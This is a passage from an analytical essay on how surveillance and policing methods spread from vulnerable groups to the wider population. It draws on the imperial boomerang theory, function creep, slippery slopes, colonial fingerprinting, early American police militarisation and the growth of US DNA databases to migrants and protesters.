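The idea of a low-rights environment therefore explains where serious harm ends up better than it explains where a tool begins. Clearview copied nearly everyone's photographs, but a false match does the most harm when the police act on it and the person cannot easily prove them wrong.

### Four channels from a foreign war to a local police force

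The most detailed theory of how these tools spread is the imperial boomerang. In *Tyranny Comes Home*, the economists Coyne and Hall argue that when governments intervene abroad, or prepare to, they can experiment with methods of control on distant populations, and that some of these methods later return. Constitutions, courts and voters limit such experiments much less abroad than at home. Coyne and Hall first set out the theory in 2014, describing four channels through which the methods return. Their main examples are the American occupation of the Philippines and the SWAT team, a heavily armed police squad trained on military lines.

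*Centralised power* is the first channel to take effect. A war moves money and decisions to the national government, and local bodies that depend on its funding become less able to resist it. For instance, one homeland security programme gave American states more than $16.5 billion between 2003 and 2011, and recipients had to accept federal assessment of the intelligence centres the money helped to run.

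Soldiers and officials who intervene develop *skills* in watching and suppressing a population, and after a while this seems normal to them. John Nelson served in Vietnam with Force Recon, an elite Marine unit that gathered intelligence behind enemy lines and usually fired first.

Those people then *move into domestic organisations*. Nelson joined the Los Angeles police, who were looking for better ways to control crowds after the Watts riots of 1965. He proposed small squads with special weapons, modelled on his old unit. Daryl Gates, an inspector who later became chief, had the rank to get the idea adopted. He wanted to call the squads "Special Weapons and Attack Team", but "attack" was politically unacceptable. The first squads formed in 1967, and every member had military experience.

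The last channel is *equipment*. Technology developed for use abroad also makes it cheaper to control people at home. A 1997 law let the Pentagon pass surplus armoured vehicles, weapons and surveillance gear to local police, who received more than $500 million worth in 2011 alone.

The theory fits Los Angeles well, although one of its examples of skills that came home, Gates's wartime service on a navy destroyer, is a stretch. It explains less well why SWAT teams then multiplied across the country. The criminologist Peter Kraska estimated that they went out about 3,000 times in 1980 and 45,000 times a year by the early 2000s. Most of that growth happened before the 1997 law and long after Nelson made his proposal. By then the squads were mostly serving drug warrants, which suggests that drug policy mattered at least as much as Vietnam.

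A method used abroad can also come home without reaching the general population. The Los Angeles police designed SWAT with riots in a largely Black district in mind, and in its first major operation, in 1969, it raided the local headquarters of the Black Panther Party. The method had spread from one vulnerable group, Vietnamese villagers, to another, Black Americans. Coyne and Hall's theory treats the citizens of the intervening country as a single population, so we can't use it to predict whether a method will spread further among them.

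It also lacks a deadline, because it allows for effects that take decades to appear and for interventions that have little or no effect at home.

### Function creep and slippery slopes

A squad founded for riots can end up serving drug warrants, and databases take on new functions even more easily. *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) found that hundreds of publications a year used the term but that nobody had analysed it. It defines function creep as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's ...". Each new use looks like more of the same, but the system ends up doing something different in kind, which people would have argued about if they had noticed. SAVE is a fair example, because looking up a voter is technically much like looking up a benefit applicant, but a wrong answer now threatens a person's vote.

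An essay for the AI Now Institute, a research group that is critical of the AI industry, argues that function creep shouldn't be treated as an exception, because openness to new functions is a core feature of algorithmic systems. It says we should expect repurposing to infringe people's rights. This view is more useful for forecasting. If a system can do other things, a buyer should assume that somebody will eventually use it for them. But a tool doesn't spread just because it can, since Dorothy's benefit card was never extended to record everybody's shopping.

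Somebody has to decide on each new use of a tool, and earlier decisions can affect later ones. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), the legal scholar Eugene Volokh defines a slippery slope as any case where a decision you might like materially raises the chance that other people will make one you oppose. Four of his mechanisms apply to surveillance.

**Lower costs.** Suppose a city is considering putting video cameras on its street lamps. If cost didn't matter, 20% of voters would want no cameras, 20% would want cameras without face recognition, and 60% would want cameras with it. But 30% of each of the last two groups think the cameras cost too much. A proposal for cameras with face recognition therefore gets only 42% of the vote (0.7 × 60%) and fails. A proposal for plain cameras passes with 56%, because it gains another 14% (0.7 × 20%). A few years later, when the cameras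 are already paid for, somebody proposes adding face recognition at no extra cost, and 60% vote for it. By voting for plain cameras, the people who wanted only those helped bring about the result they liked least.

In this example, a majority wanted face recognition all along and only the price held them back. The mechanism should therefore work only where people object to a tool's cost, not to the tool itself. SAVE fits this well, since many more states began using it to check voters once the searches were free.

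**Changed attitudes.** People who are unsure what is right often take existing law as a guide, and they may infer more from it than its authors intended. Voters could learn from red-light cameras that the state may photograph lawbreakers, or that it may record everything in public. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court let police collect without a warrant the numbers a person had dialled, partly because callers knew that phone companies kept such records. When a debate about internet tracking began some twenty years later, people relied on the case but forgot that part of the reasoning, which did not fit the internet. Volokh conjectures that attitudes shift most easily where people have no strong feelings and the subject looks technical, which is usually the case with databases about other people.

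Harmful tools can spread through small steps that attract little attention. Voters have limited time and ignore small changes. Journalists prefer a new story to the sixth or seventh step in an old one. Verfassungsblog's *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (2022) opens with a committee that had examined surveillance powers in a terrorism law and called it "hardly thinkable" to extend them to serious crime in general. People who consider such an extension unthinkable may not watch for the small steps that could lead to it.

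A decision can shift political power by creating an industry or bureaucracy that then lobbies for more of the same, or by weakening the decision's opponents. Volokh points out that when the state criminalises an activity, the people who do it become afraid to speak up. Benefit claimants who fear an investigation are in much the same position. For them, the slippery slope leads to harsher treatment, even if the tool never reaches anyone else.

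Volokh mostly uses invented examples, and he writes about legislators, voters and judges, with little attention to administrators. But many surveillance tools spread without a vote. Agencies bought location data out of their ordinary budgets, and an executive order widened access to SAVE. One step may well lead to the next more easily in such cases, since officials don't need majority support.

Vendors also help tools spread, because a company that has already paid to develop a system can sell it to another customer at little extra cost. After the Cold War, former soldiers and police officers built a small industry that sold tactical training to police forces at prices even small towns could afford. Of the 108 three- and four-star American generals and admirals who retired between 2009 and 2011, 70% went to work for defence contractors or as consultants. Failure doesn't necessarily deter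 vendors. IBM collected $437 million from Indiana before the governor cancelled the contract, and a court awarded it another $50 million in the first round of the lawsuit that followed.

But vendors look for easy sales. A firm that monitors prisoners' calls already knows how to sell to an agency whose clients can't choose another provider, so its next customer is more likely to be an immigration detention centre than a suburban school. I expect vendors to take tools from one low-rights environment to another at least as often as they take them to the general population.

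### What stops a tool from spreading

The boomerang theory includes an example of methods that stayed abroad. King Leopold II of Belgium ruled the Congo Free State from 1885 to 1908 as his personal possession. His agents took hostages, and killed and mutilated people, to make villages collect rubber. Nothing like this came to Belgium. According to the theory, the violence was too extreme and too visible for Belgian institutions and public opinion to allow it at home.

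Belgian officers who had served in the Congo later went home, but the methods used there stayed in Africa. The case shows that the return of people with the relevant skills isn't enough to bring such methods home. It is weaker evidence that visibility was the obstacle, because other differences could also explain the outcome. Belgian employers had no wild rubber to collect and could hire workers for wages. The colony also belonged to Leopold personally, so running it did little to centralise the Belgian state.

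In Coyne and Hall's theory, three conditions determine how much of the control a government practices abroad is later used at home. One is the method, since officials can import a hidden technique more easily than a blatant one. Something similar happens within a country. The Century Foundation observes that governments can watch people unobtrusively when they wish, while blunter tools, such as stop-and-frisk and searches without suspicion, are conspicuous in the lives of the people least able to object.

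Another is *domestic ideology*, meaning what judges and voters think the state may do. It restrains the state only if they find out what the state is doing. In 1974 a newspaper revealed that American intelligence agencies had been spying on anti-war groups. A Senate committee investigated, and in 1978 Congress created a special court to rule on surveillance requests. Up to 2012 the court rejected 11 of more than 33,900 requests. It probably limited surveillance more than that figure suggests, because agencies may have held back requests they expected to lose, but it did not prevent surveillance from expanding after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

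The remaining condition is the nature of the target. If officials think the enemy is already in the country and could be anyone, they have a reason to use their methods on everyone. This reason can outweigh the methods' visibility and cost. Airport screening is slow, expensive and highly visible, yet voters have put up with it for a quarter of a century. However, better-off travellers can pay for faster lanes, as the Jotwell review points out.

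Volokh adds two safeguards that a legislature can build in from the start. A constitutional right can block the later step, and a government can buy equipment that won't work with the technology it wants to rule out, such as cameras that can't support face recognition. He also thinks a firm right makes people more willing to accept the first step, because they no longer fear the next one. If so, strong rights could increase the number of tools introduced but limit how far they spread.

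Missing data can protect wealthier people from harm even when a tool spreads to them. In Allegheny County, the child maltreatment tool draws on public records, and a quarter of its predictive variables are direct measures of poverty. Families who pay for private therapy or addiction treatment leave no such record. When Eubanks wrote her book, the county planned to run a model on every baby born there, but rich families would mostly have scored low. The programme that followed, Hello Baby, also lets parents opt out, which families reported to the child abuse hotline can't do.

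People who organise can stop a tool outright, as British opponents of identity cards did. GEDmatch users won a rule change in only about a year. Benefit claimants find it harder to organise. According to Princeton CITP, Eubanks said that two-thirds of Americans will use a means-tested service at some point, but that many don't admit it and so never organise. In Indiana, a backlash did end the contract. But Eubanks's sources told her that the replacement system had almost enough caseworkers for people who complained loudly, and too few for those who couldn't.

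### Which tools should spread

Together, these theories predict that a tool will reach the general population if it takes little money or work to apply to one more person, is hard to notice and has many possible uses. Linked databases and bought location data are obvious candidates. A tool should stay with the group it was first used on, or move only to another vulnerable group, if it takes an official's time for each person and voters would feel its effects themselves. Routine searches of people's homes are an example.

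There should be two kinds of exception. Voters will accept a conspicuous tool if they believe it protects them from somebody else, as with airport screening and doorbell cameras. And a cheap, hidden tool can stay confined to a vulnerable group if the wider public never encounters the system that runs it, as with the benefit card.

The theories also suggest that data collection will spread further than punishment. A government can cheaply add a million people to a database, and most of them won't notice. If it cut off a million people's pensions by mistake, they would notice and could vote against the government.

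In 2018 Eubanks told Knowledge at Wharton that the architects of welfare systems were now aiming at programmes the middle class relies on, namely Social Security, disability, unemployment and Medicare. She cited a budget proposal to save $189 billion over ten years by reducing improper payments, which she expected to mean much more data collection and sharing. In January 2026 Medicare, the federal health insurance for older people, began a trial in six states in which companies use AI to help decide in advance whether it will pay for certain treatments. So she was right about Medicare as a destination, but the tool reached the middle class by a different route from the one she described. Advance approval had long been routine in private health insurance, and Medicare's trial resembles that practice more than anything in Indiana's welfare offices.

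Forecasters also have to judge a tool's features before it spreads, because widespread use makes tools cheaper and more familiar. Until 2025, SAVE was so inconvenient to use on voters that a forecaster applying these criteria would have expected it to still be used mostly on immigrants. That forecast would have been right for 38 years, but it was out of date within months after the government made SAVE easier to use on voters.

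## Policing methods that came home from the colonies

The claim that harmful tools spread is older than computers, and its best-known early version is about empires. In *Discourse on Colonialism* (1950), Aimé Césaire, a poet and politician from Martinique, imagined the European bourgeoisie waking up one day to full prisons and busy torturers. He argued that the Nazis had done to Europeans what Europeans had long done to Africans and Asians, and that Europeans had tolerated such treatment until it was done to them. He called this "un formidable choc en retour", a tremendous shock in return, which an English translation rendered as a boomerang. Hannah Arendt also linked totalitarian rule to colonial rule in *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951). In a 1976 lecture, Michel Foucault said that the West had brought colonial models back and could now practise something like colonisation on itself.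 Commentators still use the boomerang image, and in 2026 some applied it to the deployment of immigration agents in Minnesota.

Césaire's main point was moral, that colonising dehumanised the coloniser, so his version resembles Cohen's barometer and is about as hard to test. Foucault wrote about techniques and institutions, which historians can trace. If the boomerang is a warning to everyone, colonial methods should eventually reach people like Césaire's bourgeois, whom nobody had singled out before.

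### Fingerprints

*Imprint of the Raj* (Sengoopta, 2003) traces how fingerprinting travelled from colonial India to Britain. In 1858 William Herschel, a young British magistrate in Bengal, was buying road stone from an Indian businessman and asked him to put an inked handprint on the contract so that he could not later disown it. Illiterate people in India already signed documents with an inked fingertip, according to an essay on thespace.ink, but Herschel thought they meant this as a ritual and not as a way of identifying themselves.

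Herschel went on to collect prints from nearly everyone he met, beginning with his own. Over the years he took prints from the same people again. According to a reader's notes on *Imprint of the Raj*, these repeated prints later helped establish that fingerprints don't change with age.

Officials did little with the idea for decades. The police in India, like those in France, used a system devised by Alphonse Bertillon, which recorded body measurements, eye colour and ear shape on cards. Measuring one person could take up to an hour. Children's measurements changed as they grew, and police could not work out a burglar's measurements from the marks he left at the scene.

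A police force with 100,000 sets of fingerprints needs a quick way to find the one that matches. The Bengal police solved this problem in the 1890s with a classification system. A clerk first notes which of the ten fingers have a whorl pattern, which gives 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible combinations. If people fell evenly into these groups, the clerk would have to search only about 100 sets.

The system is named after Edward Henry, the head of the Bengal police. *Scientific Racism faced by Indian Fingerprint Scientists during Colonial Rule* argues that two of his Indian officers, Azizul Haque and Hem Chandra Bose, worked out the formula and that Henry took the credit. Several recent scholars agree, but Sengoopta found weaknesses in both sides' arguments and left the question open.

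The Bengal police opened a fingerprint bureau in Calcutta in 1897, and that year fingerprints helped secure a conviction in a Bengal murder trial. Henry then moved to London. Scotland Yard's fingerprint branch is usually dated to 1901, though historian David Arnold's *A handy detection method at tips of imperial fingers* (Times Higher Education, 2004) puts the Home Office's approval in 1902. The lead time is about 43 years if we count from Herschel's contract in 1858, but nobody then could have known what to warn Londoners about. If we count from the Calcutta bureau, it is only about four years, which left Londoners little time to act on a warning.

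The British police wanted fingerprints mainly to find out whether a prisoner using a new name had earlier convictions. Officials in India, however, suspected that people were drawing dead relatives' pensions and thought Indian witnesses could not be trusted in court. Arnold attributes the birth of fingerprinting in India to this general distrust. In Britain, identification schemes that might have seemed easy to pass got stuck because officials took the liberty of white subjects seriously, according to the notes on *Imprint of the Raj*.

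Fingerprinting seems to have spread from colonial subjects in general to people the British police had arrested, who were also in a poor position to refuse. Much of the harm did not spread with it. Repeat offenders could no longer hide their past, but giving fingerprints was quicker than being measured for an hour, and the prints could also clear an innocent suspect.

Kwet writes in *The Golden Age of Racial Surveillance* that the British imposed fingerprinting in both India and South Africa, and that experiments in using it to police colonised people spread from colony to colony. In South Africa, colonisers combined it with passes and even skin branding to control where Africans went and how they worked.

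Fingerprinting may also be an unusual case. According to the blurb for Sengoopta's book, he holds that, apart from curry, nothing else so fundamental to British life came fully formed from the Empire. This doesn't show that few police methods came home, because the remark is about British life in general and leaves out anything that arrived half-finished. Arnold, by contrast, inferred from the book that Britain had taken other practices from India too. Even fingerprinting wasn't quite fully formed when it arrived, since Francis Galton had published a book on it in Britain in 1892, before the Bengal police had their bureau.

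### Files on Filipinos and on German Americans

The United States took the Philippines from Spain in 1898 and then fought the Filipinos who wanted independence, in a war that killed about 200,000 civilians. McCoy argues in *Policing America's Empire* (2009) that the security methods Americans developed there came home through people and policies and shaped the federal security apparatus of the First World War.

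Captain Ralph Van Deman is the main link. At the Bureau of Insurgent Records in Manila, he compiled files on prominent Filipinos that covered their appearance, finances, property, relatives, friends and politics. The occupiers used such files to spot people who might threaten American plans.

Much of the technology originated in the United States. Kwet's summary of McCoy's work lists the typewriter, the telephone, Melvil Dewey's system for classifying library books and the punched cards that sped up the census. American city police forces also had telegraph and telephone networks, which soon carried 41 million messages a year. The occupiers added a way of combining such tools to watch a country's whole political class.

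Van Deman returned to the United States in 1902 and found the army had little interest in what he had learned. He wrote a history of American intelligence to change his superiors' minds, and when that failed he lobbied senior officers and the secretary of war in person. He got his Military Intelligence organisation in May 1917, a month after the country entered the First World War. Nobody had therefore used his skills on a large scale at home for fifteen years, and it probably took the war to change that.

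His organisation then worked with the American Protective League, whose 350,000 or so civilian volunteers looked for radicals, opponents of the war and German sympathisers. In fourteen months they produced more than a million pages of reports on German Americans. The files resembled the ones in Manila, but military intelligence in the Philippines had relied on the police and a paramilitary constabulary rather than on volunteers.

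This is the best evidence so far that a colonial method can reach people who had felt safe. German Americans were one of the largest groups in the country, and many were prosperous. A brewer in Milwaukee could have belonged to the general population in 1913 and to a suspect minority four years later, even if his opinions hadn't changed. But the government still singled him out by ancestry. Some of the reports probably came from his neighbours with English surnames, who had much less to fear unless they opposed the war.

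Police and soldiers also used such methods on workers. According to an essay from Verso Books, the authorities put down a 1920 uprising of West Virginia coal miners with methods perfected in the Philippines. Many American miners were white, so people could be targeted for reasons other than race. However, American employers and state militias had been fighting strikers for decades before the US occupation of the Philippines began in 1898, and it is hard to tell which of their methods came from there.

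Publicity and a change of government then slowed the surveillance. The partnership with the League became public in 1919, and the secretary of war called for an end to using private citizens as spies. Republicans cut back the surveillance apparatus after President Wilson left office in 1921. In 1929 Secretary of State Henry Stimson closed a code-breaking office that had persuaded telegraph companies to let it read private messages, and he later explained that gentlemen do not read each other's mail.

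The retreat was incomplete. The army set up another code-breaking service in 1930. Van Deman, who had retired in 1929, spent nearly 25 years compiling private files on 250,000 suspected subversives, or about one for every 600 Americans in 1950. When he died in 1952, army counterintelligence took over the archive and used it for another two decades. The FBI used tactics like his, including wiretaps and illegal break-ins, on politicians, academics and some ordinary people.

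McCoy (2017) concludes that covert surveillance resists reform and that governments easily revive it in a crisis. Van Deman's archive supports this, because he kept the files going as a retired general after the government had lost interest. It's harder to trace everything that followed to the Philippines. The army's code-breakers went through several reorganisations before becoming part of the National Security Agency in 1952, and by then the Second World War and the rivalry with the Soviet Union were reason enough for the United States to build such an agency.

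### Soldiers who became police chiefs

The sociologist Julian Go has made the fullest case that colonial war shaped ordinary policing. In a 2020 article in the *American Journal of Sociology*, he traced the militarisation of American police in the early twentieth century to what he calls imperial feedback. That year he also made the argument for general readers in an essay that later appeared in Majalla as *The Racist Origins of U.S. Policing*.

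His main example is August Vollmer, who ran the police in Berkeley, California, and became known as the father of modern policing. Vollmer had served in the Philippines, where the army tracked insurgents' movements with pins on maps and sent small, fast units after them. In Berkeley he marked crimes on a map with pins to predict where the next ones would happen and send officers there. He called this "the art of making war on the map". He also put his officers on bicycles, and in the 1920s he created a motorised unit in Los Angeles. Police departments across the country copied the maps and the mobile patrols.

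Go gives other examples. Smedley Butler, a marine who had served in the Philippines, Haiti and Nicaragua, ran the Philadelphia police in the 1920s and introduced checkpoints and hundreds of armed raids. Government reports from the first decade of the twentieth century found that police in some Midwestern cities used the same "water cure", an early form of waterboarding, that American soldiers had used on Filipino prisoners.

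City Journal, the magazine of the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, published a hostile reply. The article notes that Vollmer spent only a year in the Philippines, mostly on a gunboat, and that neither of his main biographers treats his military service as a major reason for his police career. He banned torture in Berkeley, hired a Black officer in 1919 and told colleagues who objected that they were free to resign. The article is plainly meant to defend Vollmer, but its point about the gunboat is good, because a year's service is a thin basis for a whole philosophy of policing.

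City Journal concedes, though, that the maps were a military-like tactic, and Vollmer himself described them in military terms. But John Snow had marked cholera deaths on a map of London in 1854, and New York had policemen on bicycles in 1895, before any American soldier reached Manila. Vollmer's service may therefore have had more influence on who introduced these methods and how he talked about them than on whether American police would ever use them.

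Go also says the police used these methods on immigrants and Black residents. Leading citizens of Berkeley backed Vollmer because they wanted someone to deal with Chinese gangsters and thought a man who had fought Filipino guerrillas would be good at it. His first campaigns included raids on Chinese gambling houses, and his force arrested foreigners at higher rates than people born in the country. James Robinson, another veteran, militarised the Philadelphia force from 1912, and it then arrested Black residents at disproportionate rates.

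So the methods spread from one vulnerable group to another. They weren't used next against Berkeley's leading citizens, who were the general population in this case. Those citizens had asked for the policing and expected to benefit from it. The pin map eventually covered their streets too, but using it to send a patrol car to a burgled house didn't harm the owner.

Go's book *Policing Empires* extends the argument back to the founding of the London police in 1829. Robert Peel, who created the force, and its first two commissioners had all worked in Ireland, and many Londoners feared Irish migrants. In a review of the book, Higate (2025) notes that even in Go's account the police "tempered" the colonial model because most Londoners were white. He also complains that Go uses "militarisation" as a catch-all and pays too little attention to class.

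In his review of *Policing Empires*, the historian Wilbur Miller (2025) accepts much of the book's argument for London but doubts it for early New York. By his account, an anti-immigrant party created the city's first police force in 1844 to control the Irish, and gave it blue uniforms and rifles. Within a year voters threw the party out, and the city set up a locally controlled force that at first had no uniforms or weapons. The police became more military again in the 1850s, but Miller attributes this to inefficiency and a fear of crime, which people blamed on the Irish. He thinks domestic prejudice explains the New York police better than colonial precedent does, at least until men like Vollmer arrived after 1900.

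Miller argues that even in London, politics may have mattered more than race. The police began work while the middle and working classes were demanding the vote, and the force's first leaders set out to win middle-class respect. This gave the police a reason to be gentler with people who were about to become voters. English workers, who did not get the vote for decades, had less protection.

If Miller is right, New York shows that a city can produce a militarised police force without help from a colony. That weakens the boomerang thesis but fits the broader claim that harsh methods start with vulnerable people, since the Irish in New York were poor, foreign and widely disliked. The harm also need not spread far. In Britain, Higate notes, people stopped treating crime as an Irish problem as the Irish became accepted. The police kept many of their methods and used them on other people. By the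 end of the century, Miller writes, fear of Jewish immigrants in London's East End had led to the use of surveillance tactics from India and other colonies.

### Traffic in both directions

*Badges Without Borders* (2019), by the historian Stuart Schrader, describes policing methods moving back and forth between the United States and other countries. During the Cold War, the US Office of Public Safety gave advice, equipment and money to police forces in more than 50 countries. American police officers took their own methods abroad, adapted them to fight communist insurgents, and brought the results back. A review in Small Wars Journal contrasts this account with others in which influence flows only one way.

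In *Stuart Schrader, Badges Without Borders* (Nisa, Agee and colleagues, 2023), a discussion of the book with its author, Nisa compares the pattern to a double helix, with policing at home and counterinsurgency abroad as strands of a single project. *Beyond boomerang* (Morefield, 2020) calls the relationship "fugal", since in a fugue several voices take up the same theme. Go has moved in this direction too, and *Imperial Entanglements of Policing*, a collection edited by Go and Schrader (2026), emphasises mutual connections among police forces around the world.

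This makes it hard to say who was first subjected to a method. Before the United States had overseas colonies, slaveholders made enslaved people carry written passes and sent patrols to check them, and New York required people of colour to carry lanterns after dark. An officer who later demanded identity papers in Manila or Saigon may have been continuing an American practice. That is a serious problem for the boomerang thesis, because the method didn't begin abroad. It matters less for early warning, because the method still began with a vulnerable group, and enslaved people were even less able to refuse than Filipinos were. It remains unclear whether the method then spread to less vulnerable people.

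Tear gas did spread to a wider group of people. In the 1960s, American police and troops switched from CN gas to CS gas, which was more painful and harder to aim at particular people. Officials presented it as a way to keep white police from shooting at Black crowds. Megan Ybarra, a geographer who took part in the discussion of Schrader's book, describes the National Guard dousing the main plaza of the University of California, Berkeley, with CS during a protest. Her father, who had just come back from fighting in Vietnam, was tear-gassed that day while studying in the library, the only time in his life that this happened to him.

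Gas drifts, so it can harm bystanders in much the same way as it harms its targets. This is close to what Césaire predicted, although the students in the library were harmed only because they were near a protest. American police still use CS, which the American military no longer uses as a weapon of war abroad.

Ybarra adds that police killings rose from 245 a year in 1950 to 359 in 1973, and takes this as a sign that "nonlethal" weapons did not make the police less deadly. That conclusion is reasonable, but the country's population grew by about 40% over the same period, so killings per person rose only slightly.

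Some programmes changed almost completely when they were brought back to the United States. American advisers brought police into primary schools in countries such as Guatemala, partly so that children would pass on information about insurgents. Schrader connects this work with DARE, a Los Angeles programme in which police officers taught children about drugs. DARE later spread to ordinary classrooms across the United States. A child there might have unwisely told an officer something about a parent, but that was much less dangerous than informing on one's family during a counterinsurgency campaign.

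Money and labour disputes delayed other methods. Schrader argues that counterinsurgency influenced "broken windows" policing, in which officers crack down on minor disorder to prevent worse crime. According to the historian Christopher Agee, this approach then took nearly thirty years to become widespread because it needed a lot of officers and big-city forces were shrinking. Philadelphia had 20% fewer police in 1994 than in 1979, and police unions there and in Houston used grievances and lawsuits to block changes to how officers worked. Philadelphia didn't adopt the approach until the end of the 1990s, after business leaders and neighbourhood groups pressed for it.

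Agee also doubts that federal money was decisive. Federal grants to the Philadelphia police peaked in the late 1970s, when they made up less than 3% of the force's budget. Schrader agrees that the sums were small, but replies that the agency handing out the grants had copied the structure of the Office of Public Safety and drew on some of the same people. He is probably right that ideas can spread without much money. But Agee's evidence suggests that a police force may know about a method for decades before it has the officers and political support to use it. So anyone warning in the 1960s about broken-windows policing would also have needed to forecast city budgets.

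Another objection to the boomerang image, even where the history is right, is that it puts the West at the centre of the story. It treats what happened in a colony as a test for the real event in London or Los Angeles. But American officials kept files in Manila to break a movement for independence, and those files did lasting damage there whether or not anybody copied the method elsewhere.

### Xinjiang

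A present-day version of the boomerang might start in Xinjiang, the region of north-western China where most Uyghurs live. Police there use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines data from sources such as checkpoints, cameras and phones and flags people for officers to investigate. Kwet describes a vast array of technologies for watching Uyghurs, whom the authorities have also subjected to indoctrination and brutal treatment.

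Police in other Chinese provinces also pool data and use face recognition, but that alone doesn't show that their systems came from Xinjiang, because they could all have followed the same national policy. Some of the largest suppliers of cameras to Xinjiang are based in the eastern city of Hangzhou, so influence may well run both ways here too. Until researchers find a police force elsewhere that adopted the Xinjiang platform or its software, we can't say whether Xinjiang's tools have spread.

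Even a confirmed copy of the platform in Shanghai would not prove that the same harms had spread to other groups. Police there could collect the same data on office workers without sending any of them to a camp. They could also use the copy mainly to look for Uyghurs who had moved to Shanghai, in which case it would still mostly affect the same group.

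## Monitoring tools that began in prisons and welfare offices

Few records show how colonial methods passed from one police force to another. The spread of newer monitoring tools is easier to trace, because somebody usually has to change a law, issue a rule or sign a contract before a tool is used on new people.

### DNA databases

In 1989 Virginia's state laboratory became the first in the United States to open a DNA data bank, starting with convicted sex offenders. They could not refuse to give a sample, and few politicians wanted to speak up for them. A year later the state added everyone convicted of a felony, or serious crime. According to the Virginia Department of Forensic Science's *DNA Data Bank*, the state added juveniles in 1996, people arrested for violent felonies and certain burglaries in 2003, and people convicted of any of five misdemeanours, or lesser crimes, in 2011. By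 2018 the list had grown to sixteen misdemeanours, and in 2019 the state added breaches of local ordinances that resemble them. Volokh argued that voters and journalists lose interest in small steps, and a public campaign against adding one more misdemeanour seems unlikely.

A DNA profile is a short list of numbers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *DNA Testing in Criminal Justice* (2018), these numbers originally described 13 places in the genome with no known link to traits such as height or disease, and have described 20 since 2017. But most laboratories also keep the sample itself, which contains the person's whole genome. Congress authorised a national index of profiles in 1994, which opened in 1998 with nine states and now includes all fifty.

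In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled, five to four, that police could take DNA from people under arrest as well as from convicts. According to SCOTUSblog's *Maryland v. King*, the Court held that a cheek swab is a legitimate booking procedure, like fingerprinting, when police have probable cause to hold someone for a serious offence. Justice Antonin Scalia, a conservative, dissented with three liberals and warned of a "genetic panopticon", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where guards could watch every inmate. Lowering the Bar's *Justice Scalia and the Genetic Panopticon* (2013) quotes his observation that taking DNA from airline passengers, applicants for driving licences and public schoolchildren would solve more crimes too. Fingerprinting had already spread in a similar way. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, highlighted Scalia's list of the people fingerprinted, which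 began with convicts and went on to arrestees, civil servants, immigrants and then, in some states, every licensed driver.

Thirteen years later, airports don't swab passengers and drivers don't give DNA to get a licence. The big expansion was to migrants.

Congress had made that possible in 2005. *Raiding the Genome* (Glaberson, Tse and Tucker, 2024) describes how an amendment to the renewal of the popular Violence Against Women Act let the attorney general collect DNA from anyone under federal arrest and from non-citizens whom federal officers had merely detained. Congress held no hearings on the amendment. A 2008 rule required agencies to start collecting DNA, but let the Department of Homeland Security skip people when it lacked the staff or money. In 2010 the department's secretary, Janet Napolitano, asked to use that exemption, and for the next decade the department took very little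 DNA from migrants.

In 2018 Justice Department officials pressed Customs and Border Protection (CBP) to begin collecting DNA, but CBP said the exemption still applied. A CBP employee then filed a whistleblower complaint about the agency's failure to collect it. The Justice Department abolished the exemption in 2020, after a consultation that lasted only 20 days and drew more than 40,000 comments. As with SAVE, the main obstacle to using the tool had been inconvenience.

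The FBI's index of detainees grew from 23,212 DNA profiles in August 2016 to 3,345,692 in December 2025, according to updated figures accompanying *Raiding the Genome* (2024), from Georgetown Law's Center on Privacy & Technology. Nearly a million of those profiles were added in 2025. The FBI keeps them in a larger index labelled "offender", which police across the country search for matches to crime scenes, although many of the people in it have no conviction and face no charge. Biometric Update's *Immigration enforcement drives surge in FBI DNA database* reports that by mid-2025 border officers had sent in DNA from more than 133,000 children and teenagers, some as young as four.

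The Georgetown researchers also estimate that ICE supplied nearly 920,000 of the 2025 profiles, by subtracting the roughly 75,000 that CBP is known to have submitted from the year's total. This estimate may be much too high. The FBI had a backlog of 1.8 million samples at the end of the 2024 fiscal year, so many of the profiles it added in 2025 could belong to people whom border officers had swabbed a year or more earlier.

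Legal protections weakened as the DNA database grew. A burglar in Virginia had a trial before the state took his DNA, and under *King* the police should at least have had probable cause for the arrest. An immigration officer can detain someone without a judge's approval. Some of the people Glaberson and colleagues interviewed had thought the swab was a Covid test. Refusing the swab is a crime that carries up to a year in prison, and the researchers found nobody who had refused.

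### From migrants to protesters

Homeland Security also took DNA from about 2,000 American citizens between 2020 and 2024, according to *Raiding the (U.S. Citizen) Genome* (2025), from the Center on Privacy & Technology at Georgetown Law. In some cases officers gave no reason.

DNA collection next reached protesters. In January 2026 a man named Ben was filming immigration officers from the side of a Minneapolis road when one of them slammed him to the ground. Doctors later found three broken ribs. Officers held him for about three hours and, before releasing him, photographed him, took his fingerprints and swabbed his cheek for DNA. Anderson (2026), in *ICE officers are taking DNA samples from protesters they've arrested*, found five more people in Illinois, Oregon and Minnesota who had described similar treatment under oath, although in some cases officers may only have tried to take a sample.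 Homeland Security says federal law requires a sample from anyone its officers arrest.

Four people have sued after being arrested while protesting, or documenting protests, at an ICE detention centre in Broadview, Illinois. In their complaint, summarised in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Briggs v. Mullin*, they say that the enforcement operation led to 92 protest-related arrests and one conviction, which was unrelated to Broadview. In October 2026 the government asked the judge to dismiss the case, and the docket showed no ruling by mid-November.

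This is good evidence of spread because the same department took the samples for both uses under the same statute. But six accounts are too few to show how common the practice is, and an American who stays away from immigration protests has little reason to expect a DNA swab. A rule that Homeland Security was proposing in January 2026 would apply much more widely. It would let the department collect DNA from citizens who sponsor a relative's visa or green card. The Institute for Justice (2026), a law firm opposed to the rule, says it could affect millions of Americans.

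The national DNA database held about 441,000 offender profiles at the end of 2000. By February 2024 it held about 17 million, plus 5 million profiles from arrestees, and had helped with about 680,000 investigations (Pryor, Ranka and colleagues, 2025, *National and State-Level Datasets of United States Forensic DNA Databases 2001–2025*). Georgetown puts detainees at just over 17% of the offender index in December 2025, which implies the index had reached about 19 million profiles by then.

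### The British deletions

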